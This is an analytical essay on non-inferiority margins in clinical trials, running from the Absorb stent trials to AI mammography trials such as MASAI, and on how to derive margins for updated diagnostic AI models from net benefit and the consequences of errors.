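All three parts of the endpoint were numerically worse with Absorb at one year, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Blood clots in the device, which the investigators counted separately, occurred in 1.5% of Absorb patients and 0.7% of Xience patients. Contractor and Bradley (2015), in *Absorbable stents non-inferior….but is that enough?*, accepted that the trial had met its margin but thought these figures raised the possibility of harm, and wanted larger and longer studies before doctors adopted the scaffold widely. Stone, the trial's chairman, reported in *Everolimus-eluting Bioresorbable Vascular Scaffolds in Patients with Coronary Artery Disease* that the FDA's advisers nevertheless voted 9–0 in Absorb's favour in March 2016. The FDA approved it that July, on condition that Abbott follow the patients for five years.

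In March 2017 the FDA (2017) warned doctors that failures at two years had reached 11.0% with Absorb and 7.9% with Xience (p = 0.03). If this analysis covered about as many patients as the one-year analysis, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.5 to 5.7 points. Absorb was measurably worse than Xience, and the data no longer ruled out a loss of 4.5 points. At three years, failures were 13.4% with Absorb and 10.4% with Xience (p = 0.06), and clots had occurred in 2.3% and 0.7% of patients (p = 0.01), according to the American College of Cardiology's *A Bioresorbable Everolimus-Eluting Scaffold Versus a Metallic Everolimus-Eluting Stent III* (2015), a summary updated as later results arrived. Abbott had stopped selling Absorb worldwide on 14 September 2017, according to OR Manager's *Editor's Note* (2017). The American College of Cardiology attributed the withdrawal to poor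 sales but noted that doctors were also worried about safety.

One explanation was that doctors had put the scaffold in arteries that were too small or had not pressed it firmly enough against the artery wall. The FDA's letter cited early signs that better technique reduced complications. ABSORB IV, a trial of 2,604 patients, tested the scaffold with improved technique. The gap at five years was still 3 percentage points, 17.5% against 14.5% (p = 0.03), according to the American College of Cardiology's *5-Year Outcomes After Bioresorbable Coronary Scaffold Implantation* (2023).

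The longer record also shows when the harm occurred. *Early and Late Outcomes With the Absorb Bioresorbable Vascular Scaffold* (2025), by the ABSORB investigators, pooled five randomised trials with 5,988 patients. They report hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which failures occurred over time:

| Period | Absorb | Xience-type stent | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | 12.4% | 9.3% | 1.35 (1.15 to 1.59) |
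| 3 to 5 years | 4.5% | 4.7% | 0.99 (0.76 to 1.27) |
| Up to 5 years | 15.9% | 13.1% | 1.25 (1.08 to 1.43) |

The excess ended at about the time the scaffold finished dissolving. According to Stone, Absorb's developers had planned to show non-inferiority in the first year and superiority between years one and five, so later gains would have made up for a small early loss. Those gains have not appeared. *Functional Biomaterials for Vascular Healing After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, a recent review, describes another trial, COMPARE-ABSORB, in which the scaffold was not superior between years three and seven and patients who had it needed more repeat procedures.

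The one-year test could not have settled this with any margin. Absorb differs from metal because it breaks down, and it loses its structural strength by about 18 months and disappears at about 36, so a one-year endpoint was too early to measure the effects of that process. Under the Chinese principles that Min and colleagues summarise, follow-up for bone-filling materials should, if possible, last longer than the material takes to break down. For Absorb, that would have meant a primary endpoint at three years or later. This would have delayed the approval of a device that many people expected to be better than metal, which is presumably why nobody chose it.

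### MASAI: a relative margin on a rare event

The Swedish MASAI trial applied a non-inferiority margin to artificial intelligence (AI) in breast screening. AI software sorted mammograms by risk, sent most to one radiologist and the highest-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the readers. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in Sweden.

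The investigators first checked that AI-supported screen reading was not missing cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported this safety analysis in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening…*. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, it covered the first 80,033 women, and screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

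Detection at screening is a convenient endpoint because results come quickly, but it doesn't count the cancers that readers missed. MASAI's primary endpoint was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which the investigators could count only about two years after each screening. They set a relative non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the AI group's rate could be at most 1.2 times the control group's.

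*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double…* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported a trial that randomised 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. Sensitivity was 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) with AI and 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

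MASAI passed more narrowly than its size suggests. Interval cancers are so rare that fewer than 200 occurred among more than 100,000 women. If the two groups had had the same rate, the upper limit of the confidence interval would have been about 1.35 and the trial would have failed. If AI-supported reading were only as good as double reading, a trial with this many cancers would show non-inferiority only a little more than one time in five. MASAI passed because the AI group had a lower rate of interval cancers than the control group, although the confidence interval is too wide to show that AI reduces them.

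The margin was small in absolute terms, since 20% of 1.76 is about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. An absolute margin of 1 per 1,000 would have allowed 57% more interval cancers, though it might sound strict. A trial of this size would have met it easily even with identical rates in the two groups. The relative margin is more protective when events are rare, but it requires a very large trial.

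### ScreenTrustCAD: the same women read both ways

ScreenTrustCAD used software as an independent reader instead of a sorting tool. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Mammograms that the software scored above a preset threshold went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them.

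This arrangement let Dembrower and colleagues, who ran the trial, compare reading strategies on the same mammograms. They found that two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone. MASAI compared two separate groups of women, who could differ by chance in how many cancers they had. Using the same mammograms for both strategies removes that source of error. The weakness is that if neither the radiologists nor the software flagged a cancer, it never reached the consensus discussion and could not count against either strategy.

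Both trials used a team of human readers as the reference, not an earlier version of the software, so neither shows whether an update may replace the version in use. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Larsen and colleagues found that the newer version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. In MASAI that score decided whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, so the update could change which women get a second reader. To connect version 2.1 to MASAI's result, its maker would also need to compare the two versions, much as Abbott joined two sets of stent trials. The uncertainty of both comparisons would then count towards the margin.

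## Why a margin on predictive accuracy is hard to justify

Abbott and the FDA could at least cite older trials when they set a margin of 4.5 percentage points for the Absorb stent. Researchers who test diagnostic models rarely have such trials, and most choose a round number. Most published examples compare software with clinicians rather than an updated model with the approved one, but the difficulties are the same for an update.

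### The margins that studies choose

Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, tested a breast cancer detector on mammograms from 26,000 women in the UK screening programme, to see whether it could replace one of the two human readers. They allowed a loss of 5 percentage points in sensitivity and in specificity. They judged the traditional 10 points too large for breast screening, and called even 5 "potentially still too large". They noted that other AI studies had used 5, and asked for discussions about what loss is acceptable before any further validation.

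Tani, Ishihara and colleagues (2023), in *A single-center prospective study evaluating the usefulness of artificial intelligence*, chose a margin of 10 percentage points for overall accuracy. Their software classified suspicious patches in the oesophagus during endoscopy at a cancer hospital in Osaka. They reasoned that if it came within 10 points of the hospital's specialists, they could recommend it to general endoscopists. This is a better reason than most because it identifies who would benefit. But the study didn't measure how much less accurate general endoscopists are than specialists, so nobody can check whether 10 points is the right margin. The software classified 191 of 237 patches correctly and the specialists 203, a difference of −5.1 points (90% interval −10.7 to 0.6), so the software narrowly failed to show non-inferiority.

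*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity without giving a reason. The software recognised 58 of the 60 electrocardiograms (ECGs) that experts had labelled as a major heart attack, while emergency physicians recognised 41. It correctly cleared 44 of the 58 other ECGs, while the physicians cleared 49. Its specificity was therefore 8.6 percentage points lower than theirs, and it failed on that endpoint.

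Many researchers take their margin from earlier studies. *An interpretable deep learning method for early hepatocellular carcinoma diagnosis* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points for liver cancer on CT scans because earlier deep-learning studies did. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an early study of AI for sorting mammograms, used a margin of 0.05 for AUC. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 women. Their trial management group agreed on 5 points, which they describe as stringent by the standards of older screening studies. The companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, uses the same margin.

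Other papers justify their margins by citing margins from distant fields. *CrownGen* (2025), which describes software that designs dental crowns, sets its margin at 5% of a rating scale because trials of dental restorations often allow 10 to 15 points. It acknowledges that the endpoints in those trials don't transfer directly to its own. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) defends a 2-point margin on accuracy by comparing it with an 8-point margin in a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia. That comparison is meaningful only if a wrong classification does about as much harm as a failed antibiotic course.

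*Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* justifies its margin of 10 points of sensitivity circularly, by saying that a larger drop "was considered unacceptable". *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) sets a margin of only 0.005 on AUC and gives three reasons: the margin is smaller than any difference likely to matter, about a tenth of the effect under study, and about as large as the variation between copies of a model trained from different random starting points. The last reason concerns what researchers can measure and has no bearing on how much loss of accuracy patients can tolerate.

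No systematic review appears to cover margins in AI accuracy studies. The closest, *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* (Kummervold, Johnsen and colleagues, 2012), examined 16 studies. Four set no margin, four more gave no reason for theirs, and five appealed to experts or clinical relevance. Drug and surgical trials are only somewhat better. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found that 62 of 114 trials justified their margin, and only 10 of those argued from the control's superiority to placebo. AI researchers are therefore not unusually careless, but they may not be able to use the argument from placebo at all.

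### There is no placebo for accuracy

The closest statistical equivalent of a placebo is a model that guesses, which has an AUC of 0.5, but this is a useless anchor for setting a margin. Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, compared software with radiologists whose AUC on prostate MRI scans was 0.95. Measured against guessing, the radiologists' effect is 0.45, and preserving half of it would give a margin of 0.225. Software with an AUC of 0.73 could then replace them. That would be unacceptable because a radiologist would otherwise read the patients' scans.

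It makes more sense to base the margin on what would happen without the model. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) lists the usual comparators as the clinician, another device and the standard of care. If a reference model outperforms unaided clinicians, that gain can serve as M1, and the margin for an update would be the part of the gain that users are willing to lose.

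In Kelly and colleagues' data, the software's sensitivity for higher-risk breast cancers (all invasive ones and high-grade early ones) was 10.9 points above the first human reader's (95% interval 8.3 to 13.5). The FDA uses the lower limit as M1, which here is 8.3 points, and keeping half of it gives a rough margin of 4.2. The conventional 5-point margin would let an update lose 60% of the gain that the data reliably support.

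The same calculation cannot be done for specificity. The software's specificity was 94.3% and the first reader's was 95.2%, so there is no gain to preserve and no M1. Some of the extra sensitivity may have come from a lower cut-off. A fair M1 for sensitivity would use the gain at equal specificity, which could well be smaller.

Reader studies, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software, are another source of evidence. *From X-Rays to AI* describes one with 24 readers and 238 cases for Chest-CAD, a chest X-ray product. Zhao, at the University of Oxford, led a meta-analysis of such studies in cancer diagnosis, pooling results as drug companies do to obtain M1. However, a reader study measures how much a clinician gains from using the software, whereas a test of an update usually measures the software alone. A clinician may catch some of the cases that a worse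 version misses, or may trust it and miss them too, so a one-point drop in the software's accuracy does not necessarily lower the clinic's accuracy by one point.

The constancy assumption is also doubtful because clinicians' accuracy changes over time. Kelly and colleagues set their software's cut-offs on data from about 2016, then ran it silently at two screening services in 2023 and 2024. By then the human readers had become more specific and the X-ray machines had changed. At one service the software would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first reader. An M1 estimated from the older data would not have applied to these services.

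Older detection software for mammograms has a similar history. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* describes two studies that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published about a year apart. In one, the software made screening less accurate by adding false positives and had no significant effect on sensitivity. In the other, one reader with the software did about as well as two radiologists. The studies used different comparators, so they may both be right. A company that wanted a large M1 could have cited only the second study.

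### Five points near the ceiling

Even with an agreed anchor, a margin in points allows a larger proportional increase in failures when failures are rarer, as it did in the Absorb trial. If sensitivity falls from 0.98 to 0.93, the share of missed cases rises from 2% to 7%. The table shows the effect of a 5-point loss in a population where 5 people in every 1,000 screened have cancer, or 5,000 in a million.

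| Sensitivity before and after | Cancers missed per million screened | Increase in missed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 0.93 | 100 to 350 | 250% |
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 500 to 750 | 50% |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 1,250 to 1,500 | 20% |
| 0.54 to 0.49 | 2,300 to 2,550 | 11% |

Every row adds 250 missed cancers, so someone who cares only about the number of patients harmed could reasonably dismiss the percentages in the last column and use the same margin in points at every starting level. That doesn't justify a 5-point margin, though, because M1 has to be smaller when the alternative is better. If unaided clinicians already find 95% of cases, no model can improve on them by more than 5 points, and a 5-point margin could allow the loss of the entire gain.

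The problem is clearer with specificity, which is usually close to 100% in screening. Google's software easily passed the 5-point test on specificity, yet it wrongly flagged 5.7% of women without cancer, compared with 4.8% for the first reader. That is almost a fifth more, or about 1,000 extra women in the study. With a 5-point margin, a large enough study would have passed software that flagged nearly twice as many healthy women as the reader did. Kelly and colleagues themselves warn that specificity can hide differences that are obvious in false-positive rates.

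Using the same margin for both endpoints also implies a judgement that few studies discuss. In the population above, a 5-point loss of specificity adds nearly 50,000 false alarms per million people screened, while a 5-point loss of sensitivity adds 250 missed cancers. Setting the two margins equal therefore treats one missed cancer as no worse than about 200 false alarms. This trade-off may or may not be fair, and measures such as net benefit make it explicit.

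### What AUC and overall accuracy hide

Because AUC covers every possible cut-off, a margin on it doesn't limit the loss at the one cut-off that a clinic uses. AUC equals a model's average sensitivity over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Suppose a candidate's sensitivity is 20 points lower than the reference model's wherever the false-positive rate is under 10%, and the same everywhere else. Its AUC falls by only

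0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

With enough test cases, the updated model would pass a margin of 0.05, although breast screening operates entirely in the range where the model is worse. Even the strict margin of 0.005 would permit a loss of 5 points throughout that range.

In the prostate study, the software's AUC was 0.91 against the radiologists' 0.95, and the lower confidence limit for the difference was −0.078, inside the margin of 0.10. At the cut-offs chosen for use, the software's sensitivity was 95% against 99%, and its specificity 67% against 73%. Among the 252 men, that means about four missed cancers instead of one, and about 57 false alarms instead of 47. Giganti and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the software matches the radiologists. At one of the six hospitals the software's AUC was 0.89, but its specificity at the standard cut-off was 23%, so it flagged about three-quarters of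 the men who had no significant cancer.

AUC also stays the same if a model gives everybody a higher score, as the newer tuberculosis software did. In the live phase of the Google study, the AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as on the older images, but the recall rate had risen far above the human readers'. Cushnan and colleagues dealt with this by setting one cut-off so that the software's specificity matched the average second reader's, and then comparing sensitivity. At the vendor's preferred cut-off, sensitivity was significantly higher and specificity lower.

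Overall accuracy is flawed in a different way, because it depends on the mix of cases. In the oesophageal study the software had higher sensitivity than the specialists, 68.2% against 61.4%, but lower specificity, 83.4% against 91.2%. Only 18.6% of the patches were cancer, so accuracy depended mostly on specificity. In earlier studies of the software, cancers made up between 38.5% and 56.5% of cases. If 56.5% of the patches had been cancer, and both the software and the specialists had kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the software's accuracy would have been about half a point higher than the specialists' instead of 5.1 points lower. A 10-point margin on accuracy is therefore a different requirement in hospitals with different mixes of cases.

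### Imperfect labels

Every one of these endpoints assumes that someone knows the right answer for each case. In the ECG study, two experts who labelled the tracings independently agreed on 92.4% of them, so some of the final labels are open to doubt. If the errors are random, they shrink the difference between two models, as misclassified outcomes do in a drug trial. When a share e of the labels is wrong, a model with true accuracy a agrees with the labels at a rate of

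a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

and the difference between two models becomes the true difference multiplied by (1 − 2e). With 10% wrong labels, a real loss of 6 points looks like 4.8, which is inside a 5-point margin.

Label errors can distort sensitivity much more when the disease is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have the disease and are all labelled correctly, but 1% of the healthy people are labelled as cases. That adds 99 false cases, so about half of the labelled cases are healthy. If the candidate finds 80 of the real cases and the reference model finds 90, and both have the same specificity, the measured loss in sensitivity is 10 out of 199, or about 5 points instead of 10. A larger test set doesn't help, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

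Labels can also be wrong in a way that favours one side. In the prostate study, 115 of the 252 men had no biopsy because the radiologists had seen nothing suspicious, and the researchers assumed that these men had no significant cancer. Blood tests supported the assumption for about 90% of them. Still, it meant that the radiologists were counted as right about all 115 men, and any of them that the software flagged counted as a false alarm. Similarly, if the reference model had decided who received the confirming test, a cancer that only the candidate model spotted would count as an error by the candidate.

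The definition of a case matters as much as the quality of the labels. The software's sensitivity was 54% when Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, and 91% when they counted only the cancers found at that screening. A 5-point loss in sensitivity would increase missed cancers by about a tenth under the first definition and by more than half under the second. Cushnan and colleagues add that a test set with too many screen-detected cancers favours the human readers, because humans by definition found those cancers, while one with too many cancers diagnosed later favours the software.

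### Accuracy stands in for patients' outcomes

The largest difference between these margins and those in drug trials is that drug trials can count deaths or strokes. Sensitivity matters because finding a disease should lead to better treatment, but the size of that benefit is rarely known for a given device. In a review for *PLOS Digital Health*, Lunde (2026) examined the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The review relied on ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed, so it may have missed trials registered only elsewhere. But even if ten times as many devices had been evaluated on such outcomes, they would make up only about 2% of the total.

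Without such trials, nobody can estimate how many deaths a lost point of sensitivity would cause, and a claim that 5 points is clinically unimportant is a guess. In the ECG study, the software's sensitivity was 28 points higher than the physicians'. On the days when doctors could see its output, patients had their arteries reopened about seven minutes sooner, but 17.0% died in hospital, compared with 16.8% on the other days. The study was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths and did not randomise patients, so the software may still have saved lives. A researcher could not derive a margin from these data.

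Sensitivity also gives every cancer equal weight. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with the software, the new arrangement found 231 cancers that two humans had missed and missed 40 that they had found. Most of the cancers in both groups were high-risk, so the exchange looks good. But if an update missed as many previously detected cancers as it newly found, sensitivity would not change, even if the missed cancers were dangerous and the newly found ones slow-growing. MASAI came closer to measuring what matters to patients by counting interval cancers, but that took a trial of more than 100,000 women.

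### The case for conventional margins

A standard margin of 5 points may be hard to defend, but it makes it harder for developers to choose a margin that suits their results. A developer has usually compared the candidate with the reference model many times before the formal test and has a fair idea of the gap. If each developer may argue for a custom margin, some will find reasons for one slightly larger than that gap. Kummervold and colleagues warn that investigators who set the margin after looking at the data can obtain any result they want. In the studies above, a small change in the margin would have reversed the result. Tani and colleagues would have succeeded with a margin of 11 points instead of 10, and the prostate software would have failed with 0.05 instead of 0.10. Public registration before a trial begins gives similar protection, and *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on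 ClinicalTrials.gov* treats both a justification and an early commitment to the margin as essential.

A shared margin also lets readers compare studies without first comparing the reasoning behind each one, and it keeps studies feasible. Cushnan and colleagues calculated that 470 cancers would give 80% power with a 5-point margin. On the same assumptions, a 1-point margin would require 25 times as many, and very few screening archives hold that many. The protocol for *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, a Swedish trial of cutting routine tests in intensive care, allows a 3-point increase in deaths. It explains that a margin of 1 or 2 points would need a trial several times larger, which could not finish before hospitals had adopted the practice. This reasoning would conflict with EMA's rule against choosing a margin to make a trial feasible, but readers can at least see why the margin was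 chosen. Developers of an updated model have less of an excuse for a wide margin, since they can run both versions on the same stored cases.

These are good reasons for a convention, but they concern the conduct of research rather than harm to patients. A convention also fixes only the size of the margin, so whoever runs the test still chooses the endpoint, the cut-off and the cases. In the oesophageal study, a change in the mix of cases alone could have moved the result by more than 5 points.

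## Deriving the margin from the consequences of errors

The main alternative to a conventional margin is one derived from the harm each kind of error does. Someone decides how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case, then calculates the acceptable loss of accuracy from that ratio. The ratio is still a value judgement, but other people can see and dispute it.

### Net benefit

The usual measure is net benefit, which Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare to a profit calculation that puts income and costs in the same currency. For n people, of whom a model correctly flags TP (true positives) and wrongly flags FP (false positives),

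net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

The threshold p is the lowest risk of disease at which a person would accept treatment, or a further test such as a biopsy. At that risk the expected gain and the expected harm are equal, so p times the benefit of treating a real case equals (1 − p) times the harm of treating a healthy person. The benefit is therefore (1 − p)/p times the harm, which means that missing one case is as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms. At a threshold of 2%, for example, one true case is worth 49 false alarms (*Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, 2021).

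Doctors may find it easier to say how many biopsies they would do to find one serious cancer. A urologist who answers 10 accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, which means an exchange rate of 9 and a threshold of 10%. Vickers and his co-authors apply this rate to 100 men with raised levels of PSA, a blood protein linked to prostate cancer, of whom 25 have high-grade cancer. If all 100 have a biopsy, the net benefit is

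25% − 75% × 1/9 = 16.7%

Among 100 men, a new blood marker would limit biopsies to 72 and find 22 of the cancers. At a threshold of 10%, where one cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies, its net benefit is 22% − 50% × 1/9 = 16.4%, slightly lower than that of a biopsy for everyone. At a threshold of 20%, where one cancer is worth only four unnecessary biopsies, the marker has the higher net benefit, 9.5% compared with 6.25%. Its sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% are not enough to decide between the two strategies without such an exchange rate.

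### The break-even point for an update

Suppose a candidate model has 5 points less sensitivity than the reference model, and a missed case is worth 50 false alarms. Among 10,000 people at 1% prevalence there are 100 cases, so the candidate misses 5 more of them. That is as bad as 5 × 50 = 250 false alarms. There are 9,900 people without the disease, and 250 of them is about 2.5%. The candidate therefore breaks even only if its specificity is about 2.5 points higher. In general,

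specificity gain needed = sensitivity loss × exchange rate × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

The same 5-point loss costs much more where the disease is common:

| Prevalence | Extra cases missed per 10,000 | Equivalent false alarms | Specificity gain needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 125 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 5 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 25 | 1,250 | 13.2 |
| 10% | 50 | 2,500 | 27.8 |

At 10% prevalence, if the reference model's specificity is above about 72%, no candidate can improve specificity enough to make up for the lost sensitivity. A 5-point margin on sensitivity might suit a screening programme but be far too wide for a specialist clinic that uses the same software.

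The same comparison works for the two versions of the tuberculosis software. At the old cut-off, the newer version found 17 more of the 280 cases and wrongly flagged about 550 more people, or roughly 33 for each extra case. The update is an improvement if finding one more case is worth more than 33 unnecessary laboratory tests. At the higher cut-off of 0.480, the newer version found as many cases as the old one but wrongly flagged about 64 more people, so on these figures its net benefit there is lower at any exchange rate, although its AUC is higher.

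Even the ranking of models by net benefit can change with prevalence. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* compares hypothetical cancer tests with sensitivities of 90%, 95% and 99%, where the more sensitive tests are less specific. At a 10% threshold, the test with 99% sensitivity has the highest net benefit when prevalence is 20%, but the test with 90% sensitivity does when prevalence is 12.5%.

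### Where the exchange rate comes from

Researchers can infer an exchange rate between false alarms and detected cancers from what doctors already do. Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, assumed that radiologists recall women at the best possible cut-off. At that cut-off, the benefit of finding one more cancer equals the harm of the extra false alarms, so they could calculate the exchange rate from the slope of the ROC curve. Their preferred estimate was 162 false alarms per cancer, with a range of 66 to 227 under other assumptions. Because the method assumes that radiologists already use the best cut-off, it can't test whether they do.

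Researchers can also ask people directly what trade-off between errors they would accept. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) offered 75 patients and 50 professionals a choice between two versions of a CT scan for bowel cancer. One version's sensitivity was 10 percentage points higher, but its specificity was usually lower, so more healthy people would have an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers varied the drop in specificity between questions to find the largest one each person would accept.

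| Decision | Source of the judgement | False alarms worth one case |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy for a polyp | Patients and professionals | 6 |
| Biopsy for prostate cancer | One urologist's reasoning | 9 |
| Recall after a mammogram | Radiologists' practice | 162 |
| Recall after a mammogram | Women in an earlier study | 500 |
| Colonoscopy for bowel cancer | Professionals | 1,250 |
| Colonoscopy for bowel cancer | Patients | 4,250 |

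Some of this spread is reasonable, because a polyp is less serious than a cancer and a second mammogram is less unpleasant than a biopsy. But the last two rows are answers to the same question. The patients' median was the highest figure offered, and 27 of the 72 patients with usable answers would not switch at any level.

The figure of 4,250 is hard to take literally. The researchers told participants that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 1 person in 500, so 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for one extra cancer found. By the experiment's figures, a person with a clear result on the standard scan still has about a 1 in 3,160 chance of cancer. Anyone who really accepted 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies to find one cancer would want a colonoscopy even then, which would make the scan pointless. After the researchers stressed the harms again, about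 a third of those who had refused any trade-off for the cancer scan made one, which suggests that the answers depend on how the question is put.

*Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer survey, had the same difficulty. It asked 1,018 UK adults to choose between screening programmes with different numbers of deaths prevented, false positives and other outcomes. About two-thirds mostly chose screening, and the researchers' model predicted that this group would probably take part even in a programme with only harms. About a quarter weighed benefits against harms. Across the sample, one false negative carried as much weight as roughly ten false positives. That ratio is far below those for mammograms and bowel cancer in the table, but the survey listed deaths separately, so a false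 negative mainly meant false reassurance and delay.

A third approach is to ask clinicians about the margin itself. *Noninferiority Margin Size and Acceptance of Trial Results* reports a survey of 106 clinicians who each read one invented summary of a trial in critically ill children. In every version, more children died after 7 days of antibiotics than after 14, but the shorter course met its non-inferiority margin. Of the clinicians shown a margin of 5 points, 73% would accept the shorter course, compared with 79% for 10 points and 44% for 20 points. Clinicians seem less willing to accept a very wide margin, but these answers don't help in choosing between 5 and 10 points.

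### Benefit-risk frameworks and minimum criteria

BED-FRAME (Benefit-risk Evaluation of Diagnostics: A Framework) is a method for comparing tests when one has higher sensitivity and the other higher specificity. It starts with the expected numbers of correct results, missed cases and false alarms at a given prevalence, and only then weights them. Its summary measure is weighted accuracy:

[prevalence × sensitivity + r × (1 − prevalence) × specificity] / [prevalence + r × (1 − prevalence)]

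where r is the importance of a false alarm relative to a missed case, so 1/50 in the example above. At a fixed prevalence, weighted accuracy ranks two tests in the same order as net benefit with an exchange rate of 1/r.

Evans (2023), in *Benefit-risk Evaluation for Diagnostics*, criticises the common demand that sensitivity and specificity both exceed 90%. Under this rule, a test with 91% for both passes and one with 99% sensitivity and 89% specificity fails. At 1% prevalence, the second test finds 8 more cases per 10,000 people and raises 198 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed case is worse than about 25 false alarms. Evans also compares two laboratory methods for detecting resistance to an important class of antibiotics, counting a missed resistant strain as twice as bad as a false report of resistance. One method is better by about 4 points when 20% of strains are resistant,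 and the other is better by about the same amount when 70% are.

Smith, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of three rapid diagnostic tests for bloodstream infections*, applied the framework at a Maryland hospital. They asked the committee that oversees antibiotic use to divide 100 points among six groups of bacteria, and 18 of 49 people replied. Gram-positive bacteria received 45 points and Gram-negative bacteria 55. With these weights and the local mix of infections, a test called BioFire had the highest weighted accuracy, but only by about 0.3 points. The runner-up would have come first if the committee had given the Gram-positive group about 42 points. According to the review *Beyond Accuracy*, few applications have been published outside the research group that developed BED-FRAME.

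Minimally acceptable criteria instead set a floor for sensitivity and another for specificity before a study begins. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, describe how to derive them. Researchers establish where the test fits into a patient's care, how common the disease is at that point, what happens to people after each result, and how many errors of each kind are tolerable per 100 patients. One study examined rules for deciding which children with a sore throat need antibiotics, assuming that 35 in 100 have a streptococcal infection. Experts wanted a sensitivity of 80% to 90%, and the researchers chose 85%, which means about 30 prescriptions for infected children. They also wanted no more than 40 prescriptions per 100 children, which left 10 for the 65 uninfected children and so required a specificity of about 85%.

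Others can inspect this derivation, but its result depends on who is surveyed. In another survey, 67 of 84 paediatricians would accept missing no more than 5% of streptococcal infections, which would put the floor for sensitivity at 95%. A floor also doesn't replace a non-inferiority margin. With a floor of 85%, a model with 86% sensitivity could replace a reference model with 95%.

### Running a non-inferiority test on net benefit

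The testers fix the exchange rate, the prevalence and a margin δ on net benefit before they see the data. A δ of 0.0001 allows a loss equivalent to one missed case per 10,000 people. The testers then run both models on the same people. If the exchange rate is 50, each model scores 1 for every case it flags, −1/50 for every healthy person it flags, and 0 otherwise. The candidate's average score minus the approved model's is the difference in net benefit, and the candidate passes if the lower limit of the one-sided 95% interval for that difference is above −δ.

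Suppose 10,000 people include 100 cases. The candidate misses 8 cases that the reference model found and finds 3 that it missed. It also clears 400 healthy people whom the reference model flagged and flags 150 whom it cleared. The net result is 5 more missed cases and 250 fewer false alarms, so the estimated difference is exactly zero. The variance comes from the people on whom the models disagree:

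√(11 × 1² + 550 × (1/50)²) = 3.35 cases per 10,000

The lower limit is −5.5 cases per 10,000, so the candidate fails if δ is one case per 10,000. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 11 cases, because each of the 550 healthy people has so little weight. With the same rates of disagreement, a candidate exactly as good as the reference model would need a test set of about 300,000 people for a 50% chance of passing. Collecting extra cases and reweighting the results to the clinic's prevalence reduces that number considerably.

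If several images come from one patient, the standard error must account for this. Hong and colleagues' method does so for any measure that is a smooth function of the counts of correct and incorrect classifications, including net benefit at a fixed threshold.

If net benefit included everything that matters, the margin δ should be zero, because any loss would make the updated model worse. A positive δ makes sense as the loss accepted in exchange for an advantage that the calculation leaves out, such as a lower running cost. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg treat the burden of a test in a similar way. For a model that needs an MRI scan, they subtract 1/30 from the net benefit if doctors would do at most 30 scans to find one cancer.

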